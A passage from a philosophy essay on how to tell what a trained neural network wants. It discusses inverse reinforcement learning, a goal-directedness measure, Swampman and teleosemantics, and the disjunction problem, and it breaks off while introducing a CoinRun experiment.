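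Behaviour can help distinguish the two readings if something changes the network's beliefs but not its goal. Suppose a lamp shines green when the wiring is as in A and red when it is as in B, and the network could have learned this in training. If it presses button 1 with probability 0.731 under green and 0.269 under red, the equation gives $r(L) - r(R) = 1$ both times. That is good evidence that it wants L, and if it kept pressing button 1 in B when the lamp had failed and stayed green, we could call that a mistake. If the two probabilities are swapped, the network consistently wants R. If the probabilities are the same under both colours, the test is inconclusive, because the network may like button 1 for its own sake or may never have learned what the lamp indicates.

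Repeated play also provides evidence. An agent that wanted L but kept landing in R ought to try the other button after a while. If it keeps pressing button 1, that is a sign that it wants R, but only if it can remember earlier rounds and adjust. A network that starts afresh each time would keep pressing button 1 whichever cell it wanted. The experimenter could also replace the buttons with a door onto each cell, though this helps only if the network can recognise the cells by sight.

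These tests need a network with varied enough behaviour. If the network has only one possible input, its entire policy is the pair of probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, so there is no other behaviour to test. Anyone who says it is mistaken in B must rely on a fact outside the network, such as that it was trained in A.

The problem recurs with a richer repertoire. Imagine a mirror world in which green goes with B's wiring and red with A's. The network that wanted L by the lamp test behaves there as it did before, with 0.731 under green and 0.269 under red. But now the equation gives $r(R) - r(L) = 1$ in both cases, so by the same test it wants R. Someone could reply that it wants L and is wrong about the lamp. To test that, we would need to give the network a further signal about the lamp, and the mirror world could reverse that signal too.

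### When does watching an agent settle its reward?

The lamp test is one small example of the general strategy of observing an agent with the same reward under different dynamics. Theorists have worked out when this is enough to identify the reward.

An agent's policy in a single environment usually doesn't determine its reward function. The L/R problem is unusually easy because the episode ends after one choice. In a longer task, an agent may take an action because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads somewhere good, and its behaviour shows only the two combined. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the temperature and the full policy, and that the agent is optimal apart from its bonus for randomness. They prove that, for any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. For example,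 a maze with 49 positions and 5 actions has 245 unknown rewards, one for each action in each position. The policy supplies 4 independent numbers per position, since the probabilities must add up to 1. That makes 196, so 49 unknowns remain free.

Their second theorem adds another environment. Suppose the two differ enough that no trade-off between immediate and future reward could look the same in both, a condition they call value-distinguishing. Then at most one reward function fits the agent's behaviour in both, apart from an added constant that never changes a choice. If none fits, one of the assumptions must be false, but the theorem doesn't identify which. The agent may have wanted different things in the two environments, or it may have misunderstood one of them. If rewards belong to cells, no reward function fits the L/R network either, because the same difference in reward would have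 to be both 1 and −1.

Amin and Singh showed how an experimenter could find the reward efficiently. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter can choose any dynamics and watch the agent act optimally under them. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent's choice changes, the experimenter finds where that state's reward lies between the two. One environment can hold many such choices, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

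Since agents of this kind never choose at random, the method recovers rewards only up to a scale factor and an added constant. Amin and Singh treat this as a choice of units, like counting in cents or dollars. They concede that few experimenters could set dynamics at will. A more realistic one might only move the walls of a maze. In their example, an agent always walks to square x, and it isn't clear whether it also likes square y, which lies on some of the shortest routes there. After the experimenter rearranges the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y.

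Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reach a much less hopeful result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They allow the reward to depend on the whole transition: where the agent was, what it did and where that took it. In environment A, action 1 never leads to R, so the agent's behaviour there is no evidence of how much it would value reaching R by action 1. In B, action 1 always leads to R. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given any true reward function and two sets of dynamics, one for training and one for deployment, we can pick any expected value for each action whose effects differ in deployment, and some reward function will have those values and still produce the same policy in training. The L/R calculation avoided this problem only by giving each cell one reward regardless of how the agent got there.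 That is often a sensible assumption about a goal, but it doesn't come from the policy.

Work from 2026 has turned to which environments are worth observing. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where optimal behaviour in the first narrows down the reward strictly more than optimal behaviour in the second. Every reward that fits in the first also fits in the second, but some rewards fit only in the second, and even unlimited data from it can't rule them out.

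*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing the environments in which to observe an expert. It cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In simulated mazes, a version without the initial cycling did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in rotation did with 100. Villin and colleagues prove that in environments outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations are added, because the observed environments did not expose every aspect of the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally, at a known temperature, in every environment. Their experiments used small simulated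 problems whose experts were built to meet these conditions.

All these results assume that the agent's behaviour suits each environment in which someone observes it, and this is the assumption that matters most for a trained network. A mouse with time to explore each maze may satisfy it. A network satisfies it if it can detect the dynamics from its inputs and respond, as with the lamp. Otherwise, engineers would have to retrain the network for every environment. But retraining changes the weights, so the observer would have to assume that the goal had stayed the same, which is part of what the observer was trying to find out.

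### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best fits a system's behaviour, but some reward always fits best, even if the system has no goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of how much a policy looks like the pursuit of a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much it helps.

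To compute it for a single decision, take a candidate utility function $U$, a score for outcomes. For each value of a rationality parameter $\beta$, the exponential formula gives the policy $\pi_\beta$ of an agent that pursues $U$ with that degree of competence. Of all policies that do equally well by $U$, this one is the most random, so it builds in nothing except the goal. Then find the $\beta$ that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$, and compare its predictions with blind guessing among the $k$ available actions:

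$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\right].$$

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chose at random would score 0.

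The environment is again an input. MacDermott and colleagues define their measure on a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which, with the probabilities attached. In standard reinforcement learning problems, nobody needs to write the diagram down, but someone must be able to run different policies in the environment and record what happens, so neither a copy of the weights nor a log of past behaviour is enough.

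In the L/R example, with utility 1 for L and 0 for R, the network's MEG in A is $0.69 - 0.58 = 0.11$. It is also 0.11 in B, because $\beta$ may be negative, so an agent that reliably avoids L has the same MEG as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note this and mention an optional correction that would make the value in B −0.11. In C, MEG is again 0.11, because a larger $\beta$ compensates for the unreliable controls. When the controls misfire half the time, it falls to 0. So MEG stays the same under some changes in the environment that alter the inferred goal, but a change in the environment alone can still reduce a fixed network's MEG to 0.

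They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while a wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policies scored lower for that goal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But when they had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked as if they were strongly pursuing only those squares. A system trained on the wide goal can therefore look as if it has a narrower one.

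The result also depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Any policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation gets the top score with respect to its own actions, which is the button-pressing goal again. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues don't think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be very insightful.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

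Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They begin with variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so all strategies are equally good and a mouse that hunts for cheese looks no different from one that wanders. They infer that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

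The first case doesn't break the measure. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is 0 for any utility the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of pursuit. Rajcic and Søgaard also suspect that the proof doesn't cover the black hole, because it applies only to utilities with no causal path from the mouse's decision, and an observer might draw such a path here. But by definition, MEG is 0 whether or not anyone draws the path. If both directions are equally good, every policy attains the same utility, and the most random of those policies is blind guessing, so the best prediction is no better than guessing.

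Both cases do show that some environments conceal a goal. A mouse may want cheese in a maze that has none, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The remedy is to put the mouse in another maze. Mazes with no reachable goal can also be useful. Villin and colleagues found that their procedure often chose mazes with every goal walled off, because an expert that wandered evenly in one of them showed that it valued all the reachable squares alike.

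Rajcic and Søgaard have better arguments. One is that it is unclear how specific the goal is: whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would be enough. Another is that a model of one agent in an otherwise random world leaves out other agents. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Richer models include this, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit, though a quantity can be hard to compute and still have a definite value.

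They are equally doubtful about finding goals in the internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance, and they conclude that weights do not directly encode goals. But the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so networks that compute the same function can have very different lists of weights, and a simple classifier might miss a real pattern. They concede that the classifier's biases may explain the result.

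Their other argument about internals is externalist. A mouse may be seeking cheese even if it is only aware of seeking something yellow, and an astronaut who thinks she is heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus. So a goal need not be completely encoded in the agent.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "objective" means. If it means belonging to the system regardless of its surroundings, the conclusion follows, and the L/R network is enough to prove it, since its score drops from 0.11 to 0 when someone tampers with its controls. But many quantities depend on the surroundings and not on anyone's opinion, such as an astronaut's weight, which is lower on the Moon. Once the dynamics, the outcomes and the choice rule are settled, everyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same answer.

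The weak point is the choice of outcomes. An observer can examine the wiring directly, but has to decide whether to describe what the mouse got as cheese, as this cheese or as something yellow, and the score can change with the description. Experiments can correct some of these decisions. A mouse that wants cheese will behave differently in front of a block of yellow wax from a mouse that wants yellow things. Researchers ran a similar test in CoinRun, a simple video game, by moving the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest telling true goals from spurious ones by looking at how behaviour changes under interventions, and *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this sort.

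Changing the environment won't distinguish between other descriptions of the goal. An agent that can't tell H2O from XYZ will act the same way towards both in every environment anyone could build, so its behaviour cannot show which of them it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure their goals, but this doesn't solve the problem, and somebody still has to decide what the simulation should contain.

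The same choice arises for the network that moved from A to B. We interpret it as wanting L and being mistaken if we take A as the standard, and as wanting R if we take B. Inverse reinforcement learning and MEG both give an answer once someone has specified the environment, but neither gives a reason to choose one environment over the other.

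## Does training history or the present environment fix what a network wants?

Suppose engineers trained the L/R network in environment A, scoring it one point higher for reaching L than for reaching R, then installed it in B, where the controls are reversed. We might take A as the standard, and so say that the network still wants L, because it acquired whatever wants it has in A. Several theories of content support this view because they make a state's content depend on how the state came about. The main challenge to these theories is a thought experiment about a man with no past.

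### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference. But Davidson argued that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he did not learn the sound "house" in any setting that could have given it a meaning. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts.

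Externalists disagree about this because Twin Earth doesn't settle it. Oscar grew up among lakes of H2O and still lives beside them, so his past and present surroundings support the same answer. Swampman stands among the same trees, lakes and people as anybody else, but he has no connection to them from before the lightning. An externalist who thinks present connections are enough can credit him with thoughts about the tree in front of him. One who thinks content comes from learning or evolution has to agree with Davidson that Swampman has no thoughts. Internalists can give Swampman and Davidson the same thoughts, since their heads match.

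### From selection to content

Teleosemantics is the best-known historical theory of content. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau were among the first to develop it, in 1984. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau derives first functions and then contents from natural selection.

Some traits spread through a population because of what they do. Animals with working hearts had more offspring because their hearts pumped blood. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's etiological function, meaning the effect of earlier hearts that explains why hearts exist today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help ancestral animals reproduce, so it is not a function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it faulty.

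Content comes from functions. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and a monkey that hears the eagle call looks up. Looking up helps only when an eagle is near, so on Papineau's account the call means "eagle", even if monkeys often give it when they see a cloud. More generally, suppose one part of a system responds to a state $R$ with behaviour $B$, and this part's function is to achieve an end $E$. Then $R$ represents whatever condition $C$ has to hold for $B$ to achieve $E$.

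Desires supply the end $E$. Papineau treats a desire as a component with its own function, and its satisfaction condition is the result it is supposed to produce. The function of a desire for water is to get water into the body. Evolution kept thirst because it helped animals survive, but survival also requires a working stomach. If the stomach fails after the animal drinks, the desire has still performed its function.

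For Oscar, this gives the same answer as Putnam's argument, but for a different reason. H2O kept Oscar's ancestors alive and XYZ kept his twin's ancestors alive, so Oscar and his twin want different liquids. Defenders of such theories generally accept that physical replicas can differ in what their thoughts refer to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

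A desire may hardly ever be satisfied. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau points out, but fertilising an egg is still their function. So a network that fails every time in new surroundings could still want what it wanted before.

### Learning as a kind of selection

Genetic selection cannot account for most human wants. No gene spread because it made people want a new iPhone, for example. Papineau answers that learning can select too, and Shea (2018) develops this idea in detail in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. When feedback strengthens a behaviour, the outcome that led to the feedback becomes the behaviour's function. If a child claps, sees a parent smile and so claps again, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, regardless of its evolutionary history. Similarly, when a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's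 reward centres, the pressing acquires a new function, even though it doesn't help the rat survive.

Shea calls an outcome a stabilised function of a system if producing it has contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the system's own disposition to produce it (through learning) or, for organisms only, to staying alive. His account of representation also requires the system to produce the outcome robustly, from a range of starting points and despite obstacles. The L/R network barely meets this requirement, since it has only one input and reaches L about three times in four. A robot that found another way to L when someone blocked a corridor would meet it easily. Shea also counts intentional design as a source of functions, but this source depends on the designer's mind.

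Shea's version softens the verdict on Swampman. He imagines a small machine that assembles itself by chance when an earthquake hits an engineer's workshop. It rolls along the workbench and always stops at the same point. If a random event then makes it stop somewhere else, Shea thinks nothing yet settles whether it has failed or succeeded at something new. But if the machine has been recharging from a power source at the original stopping point, reaching that point helps explain why it is still running, so stopping elsewhere counts as a failure.

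Similarly, on Shea's account, a swamp creature has no contents when it appears and acquires them gradually as it gets feedback from the world. Shea admits that denying it contents at the start is a counterintuitive consequence he has to accept. A theory based on evolution alone has a less plausible consequence, because it must deny the creature contents even after a lifetime of learning. Shea's account covers simple, unconscious representations and sets beliefs and desires aside, so applying it to what a network wants goes beyond what he claims.

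### What training gives a network

Training a network resembles learning from feedback. Each update tends to preserve weights that helped the score and change those that hurt it. On a historical theory, a state inside the network should then represent whatever it tracked when that tracking improved the score.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give a historical answer of this kind for language models. They argue that a system that handles only text, converted into lists of numbers, can have states that are about the world without anyone interpreting them, if it stands in the right causal and historical relations to the world. In their view, some models do, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, and a model needs neither images nor a body to do so.

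Human feedback plausibly matters because raters can reward answers for being correct. If a rater marks down an answer that gives the wrong capital of Australia, the update depends on which city is the capital, not just on which word usually comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to the content of a model's states and leave open whether the model understands anything.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks which kinds of training produce goals. In supervised learning, the training program has the right output for each example and pushes the network towards it. His example is AlexNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its answer for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only a score, and its actions affect what it sees next. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video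 games from the screen and the score. To do well, it had to make some moves that earned nothing at the time but led to positions where it could score.

DQN learned to do this with a method called Q-learning. The network keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, it adjusts the estimate to reduce the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

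where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with a lever that pays 10. All estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update removes the whole error. The first time the network pulls the lever, its estimate for the lever rises to 10. The next time it walks down the corridor, it receives nothing, but its estimate for the corridor rises to $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. From then on it values the corridor above a button that pays 5 on the spot and leads nowhere.

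On Butlin's view, a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to this sort of usefulness. Agents have goals, whereas AlexNet has only a function, as a heart does. A network remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from that kind of learning process.

By this standard, the L/R network has no goals, since its one choice ends the episode and cannot affect anything it sees later. A version that had to cross several rooms to reach L could have goals. A language model trained only to predict the next word has none, because its guesses during training don't affect the text it sees next. Fine-tuning with human feedback seems to meet Butlin's conditions, since each word the model writes becomes part of its next input and the score is for the whole reply.

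Butlin also considers a network trained by supervised learning to imitate the recorded behavior of a reinforcement learner. The imitator behaves in the same way, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training did not depend on how useful its actions were. He accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent either.

The imitator is a hard case for this view, since it has its weights partly because the first network's actions were useful. When a son learns a recipe by copying his mother, the salt is there for the taste, even if he has never tried the dish without it. Butlin grants that usefulness helps to explain the training data, but he thinks that applying it to the imitator itself is only a way of interpreting what the imitator does. If the recipe is a fair comparison, usefulness is also part of why the imitator acts as it does.

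Leaving aside Butlin's stricter test, historical theories imply that environment A determines what the L/R network wants. Training there strengthened its tendency to press button 1 because this led to L. If training singled out L and left no second candidate goal open, the network still has the function of reaching L in B, but now usually fails.

### Swamp networks and copied files

A network version of Swampman would have exactly the same weights as some trained network, but by accident. For all but very small networks, this is about as unlikely as the original story. Even a thousand 16-bit weights have $2^{16{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

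A tiny network could easily arise by chance. The earlier network that could see a lamp pressed button 1 with probability 0.731 when the lamp was green and 0.269 when it was red. Two numbers, one for each colour, are enough to produce this behaviour. At 16 bits each, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs, so a computer generating pairs at random would produce this one before long. Wherever the lamp is a reliable guide to the wiring, the random network would reach L about three times in four, as often as a trained one would. On a historical theory, the trained network wants L and the random one wants nothing.

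The match has to go unnoticed, though. If somebody searches through random networks for one that reaches L and keeps it, the search is a kind of selection and gives the network a relevant history.

Unlike Swampman, a copied network has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of its training, much as an animal has its parents' genes. The two email assistants are copies in this sense, so on a historical theory they share every want that training gave them, wherever they run.

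They can still differ in the wants that come from their instructions. Papineau describes Millikan's idea of derived functions, which covers this case. A chameleon's camouflage has the function of matching whatever is behind the animal. When the chameleon sits on a brown branch, its brown colour has the derived function of matching that branch, even if the animal has never turned that shade before. Similarly, if training rewarded a language model for following instructions, the state that the instruction "get Anna to reply" produces has the derived function of getting that particular Anna to reply. Training gave the model its general way of responding to instructions, and the present conversation determines who Anna is.

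### Traces of training

Real networks with different histories usually differ internally too. Mutlu (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, using pairs of small image networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

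Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks classified at least 97% of the test images correctly and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates. He then compared the activations in two layers, using a score on which 0 means perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 and gave different answers on about 3% of images. In a longer run with five pairs, the activations still differed after 50,000 updates, with an average score of 0.190.

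This doesn't settle the Swampman case, which requires identical internals with different histories. Mutlu's networks differ in both, so an internalist can explain any difference between them without mentioning the past. It is also unclear whether the networks differ in content, because new classifiers that Mutlu trained on their activations, with 500 labelled examples per digit, did almost equally well on both. He reports no comparison pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the examples in a different sequence, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks. If training leaves such traces in larger networks, an inspector might learn something about a network's past from its internals, but Mutlu did not try to infer the order from a single network.

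### Do miracles matter?

Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that Swampman represents nothing and say that intuition should give way to theory, as it did when people learned that whales are not fish. Papineau also defends teleosemantics as a claim about what representation turns out to be in the actual world, just as chemists found that water is H2O. An imaginary Swampman with thoughts is no more an objection to this claim than imaginary water made of XYZ is to chemistry, because every system that actually represents anything has a history of selection. Papineau admits that a real Swampman would make the theory false, since he would succeed by representing the world just as other people do, but without the history.

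This admission makes the tiny swamp networks more important, because it takes no miracle for a random pair of numbers to suit the lamp. Papineau could answer that two numbers are too simple to represent anything, and that complicated, well-adapted mechanisms never arise by chance. But he counts the state in a frog's brain that makes it snap its tongue as a representation, so it is unclear how complicated a mechanism must be to represent something.

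Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, restates and accepts another of Millikan's replies. The members of a scientific kind resemble one another for a good reason, which for people is their shared evolutionary history. Swampman resembles people only because a philosopher imagined him that way. So he is not an example of a thing that represents, and he cannot show what representation requires.

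Richmond thinks that Swampman is still useful for finding out which facts scientific explanations rely on. Neuroscientists disable part of a brain to see whether an animal can still do a task, and Richmond similarly removes a subject's history to see whether scientists can still explain its abilities. If one laboratory studied Davidson and another studied Swampman, and neither team knew which one it had, both could explain how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. Richmond sees no way in which either team would do worse. If he is right, explanations of this kind don't rely on a history of selection.

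Some teleosemanticists reply that Swampman starts learning as soon as he appears, so he soon has a history. Richmond answers that we could study him in the laboratory before he has learned anything. He adds that if a little learning is enough to give Swampman's states content, it is hard to see why the theory needs evolution as well.

Richmond's test is convincing for abilities such as navigation but weaker for wants about particular people. Suppose Davidson and Swampman both ask to phone their wife. Both teams would record a wish to speak to her, but Davidson married her and Swampman has never met her. Richmond sets aside historical differences like this, such as whether a man can recognise the woman who gave birth to him, because he thinks they fall outside cognitive science. Whether the email assistant wants a reply from Anna is the same sort of question.

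Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats the dispute as a choice between two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if some process shaped it towards an end. It is structurally optimised if, whatever its origin, we can predict it well by assuming that it aims at an end. For example, we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that she wants to win.

Either choice has a counterintuitive consequence. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas will briefly spell out "1+1=2". If structural optimisation is enough for meaning, the gas means something. If meaning takes historical optimisation, neither the gas nor Swampman's first thoughts mean anything. Demski suggests that Swampman's brain would soon begin to optimise his thoughts as he looked around, whereas the gas would drift apart. He finds a reasonable case for both options, and says that his discussion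 is too loose to support firm conclusions.

A comment on Demski's post proposes excluding the gas by saying that a state has content only if one mechanism produces it and another uses it, as a frog's visual system produces signals that its tongue muscles use. Swampman has such mechanisms, unlike the gas. But the commenter concedes that this may be a step towards internalism, and the proposal doesn't help to choose between environments A and B, because the L/R network is equally suited to reaching L in A and R in B.

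### Functions from present use

The purposes of the people who use a network could determine which environment fixes what it wants. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that AI systems, as artefacts, get their functions from the people who design, deploy or use them. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its deployment function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word.

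Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of a trained network cannot have functions that derive from people's intentions, because engineers mostly don't know what the components do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea. The minerals help it do so by forming the plates, so forming plates is their function. By the same reasoning, a network component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

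According to the abstract, an account of functions meant to explain representation in AI systems should meet three conditions. It should allow for malfunction, where a component fails to do what it is supposed to do. It should allow for misrepresentation, where a component that is supposed to carry information about something gets it wrong. Finally, it should fit the purposes for which researchers describe a network's internals. Etiological functions also meet the first two conditions, so the case for deployment functions rests on the third. Researchers who look inside networks usually want to predict and fix failures in the tasks people now use the networks for, which may differ from the training tasks.

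However, predicting failures sometimes requires knowing a network's training history. Suppose an operator installs the L/R network in B to deliver parcels to L, and most end up at R. The network's deployment function explains why this counts as a failure. But to understand why it presses the wrong button, the operator needs to know that engineers trained it in A.

Deployment functions also make content vary between copies of a network. Suppose a helpline uses a network to find messages from people in distress, and a news site uses the same weights to find comments that will start a quarrel. One component responds to angry wording and contributes to both jobs. Its function is to indicate distress at the helpline and a coming quarrel at the news site. A bitter joke from someone in good spirits produces the same activation in both copies. If the joke starts a quarrel, the activation is correct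 at the news site but an error at the helpline. A researcher who studied only the helpline's copy would mislabel the component in the news site's copy. On a historical theory, the component represents the same thing in both places, because both copies come from the same training run.

One copy can also have several deployment functions at once. A company may deploy a chatbot to help its customers while a fraudster uses it to write scam emails. Since design, deployment and use can all give a system functions, the chatbot has the function of helping people and also of defrauding them. Shea likewise allows a system to have conflicting functions.

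Even if deployment fixes what a network's components represent, it probably doesn't fix what the network wants. In Shea's example, someone makes a glow-worm into a switch that turns on the heating at nightfall. The glow-worm would then have that function, but it would not want a warm house. Training is a more plausible source of a network's wants because it shaped the network's dispositions, whereas a new owner's plans may change nothing inside the network.

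### Moving a network

A thinker's past need not fix the contents of their thoughts for ever. On his first day on Twin Earth, Oscar would be wrong to think that the local liquid was water. But many externalists, including Burge, hold that after enough time there his "water" thoughts would be about XYZ, like those of Boghossian's unwitting traveller. Philosophers call this slow switching. It is a useful test for theories of content, because Oscar's thoughts would change the moment he landed if content depended only on present surroundings, and would never change if it depended only on the distant past.

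Historical theories that give weight to recent events can explain both the delay and the change. They already explain such changes in body parts. A penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although its ancestors' forelimbs did. On such a theory, a thinker who moves to a new environment keeps the old contents until enough has happened there to replace them.

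A network may never reach that point. If the operators in B freeze the L/R network's weights, feedback can no longer strengthen or weaken any of its tendencies, so by Shea's learning condition it keeps the function of reaching L for as long as it runs. Unlike Oscar, who can't avoid learning from his new surroundings, a frozen network can run in a new place for years without learning anything. An assistant that writes notes and reads them back is a partial exception, because the notes come from the new surroundings even if the weights don't change.

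Suppose that the operators keep training the network in B and score it one point higher for reaching R, with the same bonus for randomness as before. The best policy for this score is to press button 1 with probability 0.731, which the network already does. On average, the updates leave its weights unchanged, and they push the weights back if they drift. But the network now keeps its tendency to press button 1 because that leads to R. On a theory that counts recent feedback, its function gradually changes from reaching L to reaching R, even though its weights may be the same on the last day as on the first.

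The table shows which cell the L/R network wants on each kind of theory, assuming that it is complex enough to want anything.

| Case | By history | By present wiring | By operators' purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in A to reach L, still in A, operators want L | L | L | L |
| Same weights, frozen, in B, operators want L | L | R | L |
| Same weights, frozen, in B, operators want R | L | R | R |
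| Same weights after long training in B to reach R, operators want R | R | R | R |
| Same weights by chance, in B, nobody uses it | Nothing | R | Nothing |

In the fourth case, on a theory based on present wiring, the switch happened the day the network moved to B, and on one based on purpose, it happened the day its operators began to want R. Historical theories don't give a date. Engineers could log every update the network received in A and in B, which nobody can do for Oscar's encounters with water, but they could not tell from the log how many updates in B the switch requires.

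## What did a network learn to want when two goals always coincided in training?

The L/R network trained in environment A, where pressing button 1 always led to L. So even a complete log of its training is consistent with two goals, reaching L and pressing button 1. This is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a network's wants from its history, and philosophers had already encountered it in an argument about frogs.

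### Fodor's frog

The simplest causal theory of content holds that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat nearby is usually caused by seeing a cat but is once caused by seeing a small fox. Joan is surely wrong about the fox. But foxes are now among the causes of this belief, so on the simple theory it means "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. Anything else that caused the belief would be added to its content in the same way, so the belief could never be mistaken. Jerry Fodor raised this objection to causal theories in the 1980s. It is called the disjunction problem because the theory assigns the content "A or B" when the content should be just A.

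A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this gets it a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. The visual state that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the state means "fly", or if it means "food" and the pellet is inedible, but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

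Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog is after flies or small, dark, moving things, even though frogs evolved among flies and not among pellets. He assumed, unrealistically, that every fly in the frog's natural surroundings was a small, dark, moving thing and that every small, dark, moving thing was a fly. Every snap at one would then have been a snap at the other, so selection could not have favoured snapping at flies over snapping at small, dark, moving things.

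The difficulty remains even if the match is imperfect, because selection favours traits for whole chains of effects. Suppose a new form of haemoglobin spreads among antelopes because it takes up more oxygen, which lets them climb higher and so reach better pasture. All three effects helped the trait to spread, so it is unclear which is its function. Similarly, the frog's detector spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this brought in food.

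Defenders of historical theories have replied in different ways. Karen Neander argues that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing", since its visual system never responded to nutritional value and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. Ruth Millikan holds that it means "frog food", because the tongue did its job only when there was food in front of it. Bergman accepts that there is no single right answer for the frog, but denies that human beliefs and desires are indeterminate in the same way.

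### The coin and the wall

AI researchers have created Fodor's situation on purpose. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right. (This is Jack Koch, not the philosopher who wrote about names in chatbots.) They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place.

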